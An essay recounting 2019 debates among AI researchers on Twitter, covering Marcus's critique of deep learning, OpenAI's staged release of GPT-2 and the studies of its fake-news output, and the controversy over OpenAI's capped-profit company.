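# AI risk on machine learning Twitter in 2019: GPT-2 and Human Compatible

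## What divided machine learning researchers on Twitter in 2019?

Machine learning Twitter was the loose network of AI researchers, students, engineers and journalists who discussed the field on Twitter (now X). In 2019 they argued about how near advanced AI was, whether it was dangerous, and whether the people who said it was deserved trust.

Researchers disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. Most of them worked on deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until inputs tend to produce the right outputs. A language model is trained this way to predict the next word of a text, and it can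 write by repeatedly adding its prediction to the text and predicting again.

Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, and Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, were pioneers of deep learning. In *Eye on A.I*, Vanian (2019) credited them and Geoffrey Hinton with much of AI's growing importance. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University who had sold a machine learning startup to Uber, was their most persistent critic. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, warned that people might lose control of very capable machines. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also led machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, criticised the laboratory OpenAI. Jack Clark, a former journalist, was OpenAI's policy director.

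OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and said its purpose was to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, Clark said in MIT Technology Review's *An AI tool auto-generates fake news, bogus tweets, and plenty of gibberish* that such technology could be used for propaganda within a year or two. He was describing misuse risk, which is harm done by people who use an AI system for bad ends. Misalignment risk is harm done by an AI system that pursues an objective its makers did not intend, even if no one means harm. A researcher could take either risk seriously while ridiculing the other.

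The record of these arguments is patchy. People delete tweets, and writers who quote Twitter tend to pick the angriest lines. Some of what LeCun wrote to Marcus is easiest to find in essays by Marcus, his opponent, who chose and paraphrased it. Attention was also uneven. In The Gradient's *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation* (November 2019), Marcus reported that an economist's tweet praising an interview with GPT-2 had spread about 75 times as widely as the same economist's correction. Interviews can fill some gaps. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's study of how AI researchers share their work, drew on 42 interviews as well as blogs and Twitter. Tweets alone can show what someone said and when, but they are poor evidence of how many researchers agreed.

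### Marcus's case against deep learning on its own

The longest-running quarrel was about whether deep learning could reach AGI at all. If it could, a laboratory that kept enlarging its networks might build something dangerous fairly soon. Marcus (2018) wrote in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that apocalyptic fears still seemed to be science fiction. He worried more that hype would end in disappointment and a collapse of funding, an "AI winter". But researchers who were optimistic about deep learning did not always worry about its risks. LeCun had high hopes for neural networks and still dismissed fears of an AI takeover.

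Marcus listed ten concerns and traced many of them to a single weakness he had found in a 1997 experiment. He trained small networks on the rule f(x) = x, which simply returns the number it is given. The networks received each number in binary, one digit per input unit, and every number in the training set was even, so the last digit was always 0. The networks often answered correctly on even numbers they had not seen, but they failed every time on odd numbers. For example, given 15 (1111 in binary), they returned 14 (1110).

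The network failed because nothing in training had required the last output unit to produce a 1. A person can see from a few examples that the rule is to copy every digit, whereas the network adjusted each output to fit its training examples. Adding units and layers did not help. In Marcus's terms, networks could interpolate between familiar examples but could not extrapolate beyond them.

He admitted that these were toy networks, so he needed newer evidence. He cited Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who in 2017 added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading test, which cut the average accuracy of sixteen models from 75% to 36%. He also cited researchers at the company Vicarious, who found that a system that had learned the Atari game Breakout failed when they moved the paddle to a different height.

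Marcus also wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a definition and worked best with thousands or millions of examples. A person who is told that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 can immediately say whether they have one. He added that deep learning could not draw open-ended inferences from what it read. People understand that John is the one leaving in "John promised Mary to leave," and that "John promised to leave Mary" means something else.

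His remedy was a hybrid system that joins a neural network to symbols and explicit rules. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, gave a small example from his work with the psychologist Steven Pinker on how children learn the English past tense. A rule adds "-ed" to any verb stem, and a network-like memory stores the exceptions. For "sing", the system retrieves "sang" from memory. For an invented verb, it finds nothing in memory and applies the rule, with no training examples needed. Networks without the rule made odd mistakes, and one from the 1980s turned "mail" into "membled".

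In September 2019, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *Rebooting AI*, which presented the argument to general readers. They said that trustworthy AI would need enough common sense to think through the likely consequences of its actions. They also proposed six questions to ask about any announced breakthrough, including what the system actually does, rhetoric aside, and whether outsiders can try it. When asked for an example of the combination he wanted, Marcus said in Synced's *AI Hasn't Found Its Isaac Newton* (2019), "I don't think that what I want exists in AI yet."

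### From LeCun to the Montreal debate

Marcus's 2018 paper drew an angry response within days. Han (2018), in *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash*, correctly predicted that there would be more AI debates on Twitter that year. In late November Marcus shared an interview in which Bengio said that deep learning needed to be extended to reasoning and causality. Marcus said this was close to what he had written in 2012. LeCun objected, and by 27 November he and Marcus were arguing on Twitter. The Next Web covered the dispute in *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter*.

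A week later, Marcus wrote in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018) that LeCun had claimed Marcus hated deep learning and had no right to criticise it because he did not develop algorithms. The tweets that survive word for word are milder. LeCun told Marcus to stop "making a career of criticizing it without proposing practical alternatives", then granted that a critic need not have an alternative, but added that getting credit for the solution required one. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher who also took part, made the more technical point that nobody had proved any limit on what deep learning could do and that the methods kept changing. Marcus conceded the lack of proof and pointed to failures that people had already observed.

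The next big dispute began in October 2019, when OpenAI announced that it had used neural networks to solve a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. Marcus objected on Twitter that the networks had learned only to move the fingers, while a conventional algorithm from 1992, which involved no learning, had worked out which faces to turn. The cube also contained Bluetooth sensors. *Issue 10* of the newsletter The Batch reported a success rate of 60% for cubes that needed 15 rotations or fewer and 20% for those that needed 26 or more. Marcus called the work impressive but mischaracterised, and suggested "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning" as a better title.

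Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI's head of robotics, answered Gary Marcus point by point. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) reported that Zaremba acknowledged weaker results without the sensors and blamed the vision system. Marcus then claimed that the success rate on fully scrambled cubes without sensors was zero. "Not true Gary," Zaremba replied. The most popular comment on Reddit called Marcus's summary "much more misleading than the blog post". *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, in The Batch, reported that others argued the robot could also have learned to plan the moves with more training.

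Both sides agreed that a network controlled the fingers and that an old algorithm chose the moves. They argued mostly over the verb "solve", and Marcus had a point there, because The Washington Post had to correct its story to say that the research was about manipulating the cube, not solving the puzzle.

The tone was better between Marcus and Bengio, who met on 23 December 2019 for a two-hour public debate at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reported common ground on hybrid systems and disagreement over terminology and the history of the methods. Bengio even spoke of networks that could pass variables by name, which Marcus recognised as a standard technique in symbolic programming.

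The exchange that followed was mostly about what "deep learning" means. *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, the event's web page, lists five replies between 26 December and 1 January. Marcus opened with an essay on "the deep learning pivot", Bengio answered the same day, and on 27 December Bengio issued a definition of deep learning. Marcus later told MIT Technology Review that in the debate Bengio had described deep learning's only commitment as being neurologically based. Under a definition that broad, a network that handles variables still counts as deep learning, and "deep learning is not enough" can hardly be true. Marcus used the term for the networks people were actually training, which had no built-in machinery for symbols. Bengio had therefore changed course by Marcus's definition, but by his own, researchers in the field were doing what they had always meant to do.

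The disagreement was also about credit. If the field was changing course, Marcus had been right since 2012 and deserved some acknowledgement, but if it was only growing, he had spent years attacking a position that few people held. LeCun thought the second was true. When Marcus urged people to stop pretending that object recognition was solved, LeCun replied that Facebook had a huge team "pretending" to work on it.

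The charge of caricature was partly fair. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had written in *Nature* in 2015 that major progress would come from combining learned representations with complex reasoning. Marcus also removed a paragraph about LeCun from his November 2019 essay after LeCun complained, accepting that a headline might have misrepresented him. But the two sides would have disagreed however they defined their terms. The same *Nature* article called for replacing rule-based manipulation of symbols with operations on large vectors (long lists of numbers). Marcus thought reasoning needed symbolic machinery, while his opponents expected networks to learn to reason without it.

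### The tests of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages, with no grammar or facts built in. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The New Yorker in October 2019 that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus thought prediction was only one part of understanding, and that month he began posting the model's mistakes on Twitter. He showed that it could not count. According to Marcus's paraphrase, LeCun replied that this was a quirk of numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the model on.

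So Marcus widened the tests. He typed the beginning of a passage and let GPT-2 continue it. He published the results in The Gradient on 25 January 2020 as *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. *The Next Decade in AI* added a few more examples the following month.

| What Marcus typed | What GPT-2 continued with |
|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then another; the total is | five |
| Four plates with one cookie on each; the total is | 24 |
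| Six frogs on a log, two leave, three join; the number is now | seventeen |
| Clothes left at the dry cleaners and not yet picked up; where are they? | at my mom's house |

GPT-2 nearly always supplied the right kind of word, such as a number or a place, but usually not the correct one. After "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" it wrote "Greek", and it also named the right language for Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. For five places that Marcus expected to be rarer in its training text, it got only one right, and it wrote "English" for Hamburg. Its accuracy was about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark that Marcus presented in December 2019.

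These numbers call for some caution because a critic of the model chose the prompts, and the essay gives neither the number of questions in the benchmark nor a human score. GPT-2's answers also changed from one run to the next, and its training rewarded likely continuations, which are not always correct, since many stories on the internet contain wrong sums. Still, a system that kept track of the frogs would rarely answer seventeen, so Marcus's verdict is accurate as a description of GPT-2.

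### What later models did to the argument

It did much worse as a forecast. OpenAI released a far larger model, GPT-3, in 2020, and bloggers who retried Marcus's prompts found that it handled them well. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, wrote that the new model still had "no idea what it's talking about", and gave new examples of its failures. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander described a cycle in which Marcus shows that a model fails at something trivial, a bigger model succeeds at it, and the objectors move on to something slightly less trivial. Marcus replied, in a passage Alexander quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, that for any given example "the probability of a correct answer has gone up" but the underlying problem remained.

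Several of Marcus's 2018 claims are now out of date. He wrote that deep learning had little to offer on commonsense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Current language models answer these easily, and they can apply the definition of a new word like "schmister" as soon as they read it. The suggestion that deep learning was approaching a wall was badly wrong. Marcus did qualify nine of the ten headings in his list with "thus far".

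Marcus was less careful in 2020, when he wrote that systems without detailed, structured internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2". This prediction is hard to refute, because anyone shown a network that reasons well can say that it must have acquired such models in training. If so, the network learned what Marcus thought engineers would have to build in.

Other parts of Marcus's case have held up better. Language models still learn from vastly more text than any child hears, and they still make confident mistakes. It has become harder to test whether they extrapolate, because their training data includes much of the internet, so few questions are certainly outside it. Marcus kept arguing for hybrids, and in 2025 he counted language models that write and run code as examples.

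The two readings conflict most directly over mathematics. By late 2026 language models were writing proofs of long-open problems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step by fixed rules. Marcus can call this a hybrid, and it is one by the standard he used in 2020, when he applied the term to Google Search, the Go program AlphaGo and OpenAI's robot hand, all of which combine networks with symbolic components. His opponents can answer that the roles have since reversed. In the robot hand, a symbolic algorithm worked out the solution and a network moved the fingers. With Lean, the network finds the argument and the symbolic program checks it, though some routines also fill in small steps. This supports Marcus on reliability, because the guarantee of correctness comes from the rules, but it counts heavily against the view that networks would need symbolic machinery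 to do the reasoning.

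## Was OpenAI right to hold back GPT-2, or was it seeking attention?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and said in the same post that it would not publish the full model. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least three points from other users as a rough filter for quality.

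The sample people remember began with a human-written prompt about scientists who discover a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the story with a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, who finds a valley with a natural fountain. The text reads much like a news story, though it gives the unicorns four horns. Interweave Consulting's *GPT-2* (2019) reprinted the sample with OpenAI's label, "10 tries", so OpenAI did not claim that GPT-2 wrote this well every time.

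In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing as possible misuses. It published a technical paper, the code for producing text and a much smaller version of GPT-2, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

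OpenAI did not give the policy a name, staged release, until May. Staged release means publishing successively larger versions of a model, with time between them to study the effects. OpenAI later revised its parameter counts, so the same model can be listed with two different sizes.

| Release date | Parameters, first count | Parameters, later count |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 117 million | 124 million |
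| May 2019 | 345 million | 355 million |
| 20 August 2019 | 762 million | 774 million |
| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |

### How OpenAI reached the decision

The best account of events inside OpenAI comes from Shevlane, who interviewed several people involved. A senior staff member, whom he calls Cameron, said that colleagues spent much of 2018 playing with the model and asking people whether "deep fakes for text" were a worry. Some of those people told them not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, at an airport, Cameron generated fake news about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Cameron posted the results to colleagues, noting how many attempts each had taken, and the quality alarmed them.

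OpenAI also had motives besides fear of misuse. Cameron said the decision was partly "a symbolic thing", and described the thinking as "What if we take a stance and do something different to the default?" The default in AI research was to publish everything. Cameron expected much more capable models within a few years and thought researchers should practise holding things back while it still looked like a joke. OpenAI also wanted to frame the subject before Google, whose researchers had in January named "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting use for a similar system.

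By its own staff's account, OpenAI was seeking attention, but for an argument about publishing rather than to advertise a product by inventing a danger. These recollections come from people with a reputation to defend, but Cameron had little to gain by admitting to the symbolism.

### The accusations

Many researchers thought the advance was too ordinary to deserve either the secrecy or the headlines. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, made this case within days on his blog, Approximately Correct. He called GPT-2 good work of a kind he would expect within a month or two from "any of tens of equally strong NLP labs" (NLP is natural language processing). He had considered machine-generated text a risk since 2015, when he trained networks to fake product reviews, but he wondered what one laboratory could achieve by withholding a model that others would soon match.

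A researcher whom Shevlane quotes made the same point in a sarcastic tweet, saying that GPT-2 had beaten the record on a collection of Wikipedia articles by 0.8, "so it's dangerous now". The measure is perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. GPT-2 scored 17.48, and the previous record was 18.3. But this was the smallest perplexity gain OpenAI listed. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage from its wider context, perplexity fell from 99 to 8.6. The method was ordinary, as Lipton said, but GPT-2's ability to stay on a subject for several paragraphs was new.

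Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, took OpenAI's side. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), he wrote that academics in the field were mostly hostile, while reactions elsewhere mixed amazement with concern. In computer security, a zero-day is a weakness that attackers can exploit before anyone has prepared a defence. By that analogy, it matters little whether the technique is new to specialists if the public has never seen its results.

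The complaint about journalists was simpler, and it was correct. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, tweeted on 19 February that reporters had seen the large model while, as far as he knew, no researchers had. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* confirmed that OpenAI had briefed selected reporters under an embargo, and EFF, the digital rights group, also said a few of them had access to the full model. The Guardian told readers in one of the resulting headlines to "brace for the robot apocalypse". OpenAI's representatives later said they had been worried about text generators in general and did not know GPT-2 to be dangerous, which few people would have guessed from the headlines alone.

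Jack Clark said on Twitter that the aim was to discuss how to assess such risks and who should do it. Lipton, replying to a reader who raised the same defence under his post, wrote that "a PR stunt is the wrong vehicle" for a serious discussion. Ryan Lowe, another researcher, was kinder. He pointed out in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that OpenAI had stated how many attempts each showcased sample took, which most papers, including his own, do not.

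Anima Anandkumar attacked the policy hardest. She called it "Malicious BS" in a tweet and told The Verge, in *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019), that it had "put academics at a big disadvantage". She argued that universities cannot easily afford to train models of this size and depend on rich laboratories to share them, while a malicious group with funds could build its own. She told VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* that withholding models does most harm to students and to researchers in marginalised communities. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied that they were not confident people would use the model more for good than for harm, and that they were considering access for vetted partners.

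OpenAI gave outside researchers limited access to GPT-2. Its later report named four partner institutions, and several researchers who wanted to study the model trained their own copies because they could not get the original on workable terms. Suspicion of OpenAI's motives also grew in March, when it set up a company that could take investors' money.

Yann LeCun thought the fear was silly. In a tweet he labeled as trolling, he said that every new human could potentially spread fake news and conspiracy theories, and asked, "Should we stop making babies then?" The joke leaves out cost. A person takes decades to grow up and then writes one article at a time, whereas OpenAI was worried about software that makes each fake article cheaper to produce. Lowe usefully separated the question of whether GPT-2 was good enough from the question of whether a freely available model that produced unlimited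 human-quality text on any chosen theme could be bad. He thought it could.

Two essays in The Gradient debated the decision at length. Hugh Zhang argued for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. The reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, denied that wider access to AI is good in itself and questioned the popular comparison with Photoshop, which had also let people make fake media.

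The last objection was that others would copy GPT-2 so quickly that the policy was pointless. Unlike most of the dispute, this could be checked against later events. Sam Bowman of New York University said in Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* that the policy "feels like a worst-of-both-worlds compromise", slowing researchers down with no real long-term gain in safety. OpenAI had conceded in February that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it was betting that they would be few and that the discussion was worth having in the meantime.

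### What happened when others copied the model

The first serious test came in late May, when Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI trained Grover, a family of models like GPT-2 but built to write fake news. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The team also turned Grover into a detector and argued that a good generator is the best defence against its own output.

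Zellers partly followed OpenAI by holding back the largest generator, which researchers could request by email, but he published the training code. He told Shevlane that his vetting consisted of searching for the sender's name on Google. He thought secrecy was the greater danger, because researchers who could not study a model would have no defence when an adversary built one. This argument is convincing for detection software but less convincing as a general rule, because studying a harmful technology does not always reveal how to defend against it.

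In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had copied the full model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had never worked with this type of network before. The work took him about 200 hours and used computing time that he valued at $43,000, which Google provided for free. Clark called him and described how Russia had used disinformation around its annexation of Crimea, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing.

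Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, persuaded Leahy with a quite different argument. Shlegeris doubted that GPT-2 itself would do much harm. He worried more about far more powerful future systems, and he saw staged release as an early step towards norms of caution that would keep laboratories from releasing systems before they were confident the systems were safe. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept his model private. He wanted researchers who were unsure how dangerous their work was to be able to take their time without being mocked, and he did not want to become famous as the first person to break that norm. His model later proved much weaker than GPT-2, so little was lost by withholding it. However, Shlegeris's argument was about misalignment risk, while OpenAI had publicly justified its policy almost entirely by the risk of misuse.

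On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, put a 1.5-billion-parameter copy online for anyone to download. They had used $500,000 worth of free Google computing. Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of it was wasted and that someone willing to wait a month or so could have made the copy for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2 and let the user choose a style, including that of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. The Grover team published its largest model the same month.

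Shevlane estimates that the policy delayed a malicious person's access to a model like the full GPT-2 by about 4 to 7 months. The low end fits late May, almost four months after the announcement, when a plausible name and a university address might have been enough to get the largest Grover model from Zellers. The high end fits September, when anyone could get such a model without asking. OpenAI still withheld its own largest model until 5 November, saying it wanted to provide "a test case of a full staged release process", but by then the delay protected nobody.

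These months count against the confident predictions on both sides. Lipton's estimate of a "month or two" was too short for a model that the public could download, but Bowman was right that the effect would not last. According to Gokaslan, Google had a commercial reason to shorten the effect because its cloud computing team wanted papers that showed off its chips. The team asked the Brown students to publish quietly because Leahy had attracted too much attention.

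OpenAI had more success with companies. Hugging Face, a firm committed to open software, said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 thought the fear of fake news was exaggerated but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues. Nvidia, where Anandkumar directed research, trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the trained model. Cameron attributed this to fear of bad publicity. If he is right, the intense media coverage that researchers resented also made the policy work, at least with companies that worried about their public image.

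### The evidence on fake text

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) collects OpenAI's findings. The most useful part is a pair of studies in which Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed news stories written by GPT-2.

In the first study, the models continued a real New York Times article, and the researchers picked the most readable three or four of 20 attempts. People found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to the figure for real Times articles. These results show what GPT-2 could do with a human editor, which is a realistic setup for a small propaganda operation but not for mass spam.

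So the second study removed the editor. Each of the three models wrote 300 stories from the opening sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program stripped out stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people read one story each and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added up the ratings and converted them to a scale of 1 to 10.

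| Model | Mean credibility (1–10) |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing the largest. The same results give less support to the August release of the 774-million-parameter model, because the large increase in credibility came between the 355-million-parameter model and that one. The second study also used a single topic and compared the models only with one another, so it doesn't show how far 6.91 is from the score of a genuine article.

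Readers' written comments are more striking than the averages. One noticed that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Many others spotted mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible, and nobody said they suspected that a machine had written it. Gary Marcus's tests had shown that GPT-2 could not keep track of simple facts, but that often did not stop these readers from finding its stories plausible.

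Software was better than people at spotting GPT-2's text. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs could tell GPT-2's output from real web text 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI then adapted RoBERTa, an existing language model, into a detector that was about 95% accurate on the largest GPT-2 when tested on 5,000 real and 5,000 generated passages, each several hundred words long. Accuracy fell to roughly 90% for 70-word texts, and it could drop close to chance when the detector had trained on output from a smaller model or on text generated with different settings.

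Even a detector with 95% accuracy would mostly flag posts by people if synthetic posts were rare. Suppose that one post in a hundred is synthetic and that the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. Out of 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and 495 of the 9,900 written by people, so about five in six flags would be false positives. OpenAI itself said that the detector was not accurate enough to use alone.

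To look for actual misuse, Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums with a history of disinformation and hate. They saw people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but found no sign that these people had the skill to do it, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. They attributed the discussion to press coverage, so OpenAI's warning had probably publicized the idea. They also knew that several governments had experimented with language models, and they admitted they had little chance of seeing what a state or a competent criminal group was doing.

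These results support OpenAI's decision to release the model in November more than they support its critics in February. Nobody had them when OpenAI made its first decision, and getting them was worth a few months' delay. The more serious harm was to researchers without access, and OpenAI could have reduced it by admitting far more than four partners. OpenAI's handling of the press is harder to defend.

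### Brundage's complaint and Claude Mythos Preview

The dispute resumed in March 2025, when OpenAI published a statement of its approach to safety. In it, OpenAI attributed its handling of GPT-2 to an older view that AGI would arrive in one sudden jump, so even weak systems called for caution out of proportion to their power. OpenAI now expected gradual progress and preferred to release each system and learn from its use. Brundage, who had left the company the year before, accused it of "rewriting history", as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. He said that GPT-2's release had been gradual, with lessons at every step, and did not depend on expecting a sudden jump. He argued that even if the caution turned out to be unnecessary, that did not make it unreasonable given what people knew in 2019.

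Brundage has the stronger argument, with one reservation. OpenAI did release GPT-2 in steps and publish what it learned, but its February announcement promised only a further discussion, and it did not describe the release as staged until May. Cameron's remark about preparing for later models also lends some support to the company's version. But Cameron expected those models to arrive through rapid, continuing progress, which is close to the view OpenAI adopted in 2025.

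Clark has been more willing to admit a mistake, at least about timing. In a 2024 essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he compared forecasting AI's dangers to trading shares, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison noted that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20.

Laboratories that wanted to limit access had meanwhile found a more reliable method. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and let people use it remotely, so that it could watch for abuse and cut users off, which it could not have done if people had downloaded the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which its makers tried to release in stages in 2022. The model leaked 12 days after they first offered remote access.

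In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models, and offered it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The decision invited comparison with GPT-2 because a company was again telling the public that its own product was too risky for general use. Three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, including Clark, had also gone on to help found Anthropic.

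Anthropic pointed to a more specific danger this time, its model's ability to break into software, whereas OpenAI in February 2019 had listed several ways people might misuse GPT-2 and admitted that it was unsure of its decision. People with early access to Anthropic's model could also use it to help patch software flaws, but early access to GPT-2 could not have made readers less credulous. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI could not rely on such safeguards once it had published GPT-2 itself, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without them.

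## Why did OpenAI's capped-profit company anger researchers?

On 11 March 2019, less than four weeks after withholding GPT-2, OpenAI announced that most of its staff now worked for a new company, OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that investors could fund but not run. OpenAI called it a "capped-profit" company because investors' returns would stop at a set multiple of their investment, and anything above that would go to the original nonprofit.

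OpenAI created the capped-profit company because of the cost of AI research. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. The same day, Sutskever wrote in a Reddit comment quoted by TechCrunch that there was "no way of staying at the cutting edge of AI research" without spending far more on computing. Researchers were expensive too. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, reported that OpenAI had paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. People who donate to a nonprofit get no money back, so OpenAI wanted to offer investors and employees a share of any success.

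The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions, such as payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed paperwork accepting that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake.

For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit, but if it earned $500 million, the investor would keep it all. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected lower multiples in later rounds.

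### The objections

The fullest account of how researchers reacted is *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, a blog post that machine learning researcher Alex Irpan wrote the next day. He did not publish it until 2020 because "lots of people were yelling" and he did not want to get involved. The post summarises the arguments without naming the people who made them, so it is better evidence of what the two camps thought than of how large they were.

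Many critics felt betrayed because OpenAI's founders had written in 2015 that they wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Some researchers had valued OpenAI because it was not just another AI startup, and they now asked how it differed from the others. In the press, Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) wrote that OpenAI had switched sectors "willy-nilly", and Vice wrote that "we've never been able to rely on venture capitalists to better humanity."

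The size of the cap made this worse. TechCrunch wrote that it could see why some people thought the company was "limited" in name only, and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment would have served many of the same goals. OpenAI answered that AGI would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, so most of the money would still reach the nonprofit. TechCrunch compared this to offering great terms on Martian real estate. The cap would limit investors' returns only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale, so people who thought AGI was far away had no reason to be impressed.

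Critics also asked what would prevent further changes. Irpan reported their worry that the cap might later rise from 100 times to 1,000 times, or that board members with a stake might use their wealth to take over the board's decisions. OpenAI had openly allowed for changes, writing in the announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes."

### The defence, and why it persuaded so few critics

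According to Irpan, most of the people who thought the change made sense believed AGI had a serious chance of arriving soon, which he put at roughly 5% or more. If they were right, a laboratory that could not afford enormous computing power would have no influence over how AGI turned out, and nobody would consult it about policy. They saw taking investors' money as a necessary evil, and the cap and the board rules as ways to limit the damage.

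Irpan was mildly on their side, although he put the chance of AGI by 2045 at only 10%. (He had changed that date to 2035 by the time he published the post.) He thought companies could take even existential threats seriously, because "You can't make money if you're dead." He also noticed that current and former OpenAI employees were tweeting cautious support after a lot of internal discussion, but warned that this was a biased sample, because employees who disliked the plan had good reasons to keep quiet.

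Irpan saw the anger as a continuation of the GPT-2 dispute. People who already thought OpenAI exaggerated its work for publicity took the new company as further proof that it was "burning research goodwill to funnel money into GPUs", the chips used to train neural networks. OpenAI's defenders responded with blog posts that explained its reasoning again. Irpan thought this was a waste of effort because the critics understood the reasoning but "don't think OpenAI believes their own argument." They thought OpenAI talked about AGI only to stay solvent, and Irpan guessed that the older ones had seen many companies mislead investors this way.

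The argument made no progress because a better case for buying computers could not convince someone who doubted the sincerity of the people making it. Irpan blamed both camps, since neither could imagine that the other honestly held its view about when AGI would arrive.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI was sincere about needing money. It wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected to need "substantial resources", so it did not invent the need after the controversy over GPT-2. Its estimate of billions of dollars was also right, as Microsoft alone had reportedly committed more than $13 billion by 2024. This evidence doesn't show whether the founders also wanted to get rich, which would be compatible with needing the money.

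### Microsoft's billion dollars

In March 2019 OpenAI said that it would work only on new AI technology, not commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after building safe AGI. That plan lasted until July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman, told Kahn there was no contradiction. He said licensing would pay for the work on AGI, and OpenAI could refuse any license that went against its mission. Microsoft received a significant minority stake and the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board, which it had not yet used. OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's cap, though the press later reported a rumour that it was 20 times the investment. Some of the billion was likely to return to Microsoft, because OpenAI planned to run its research mainly on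 Microsoft's cloud computers.

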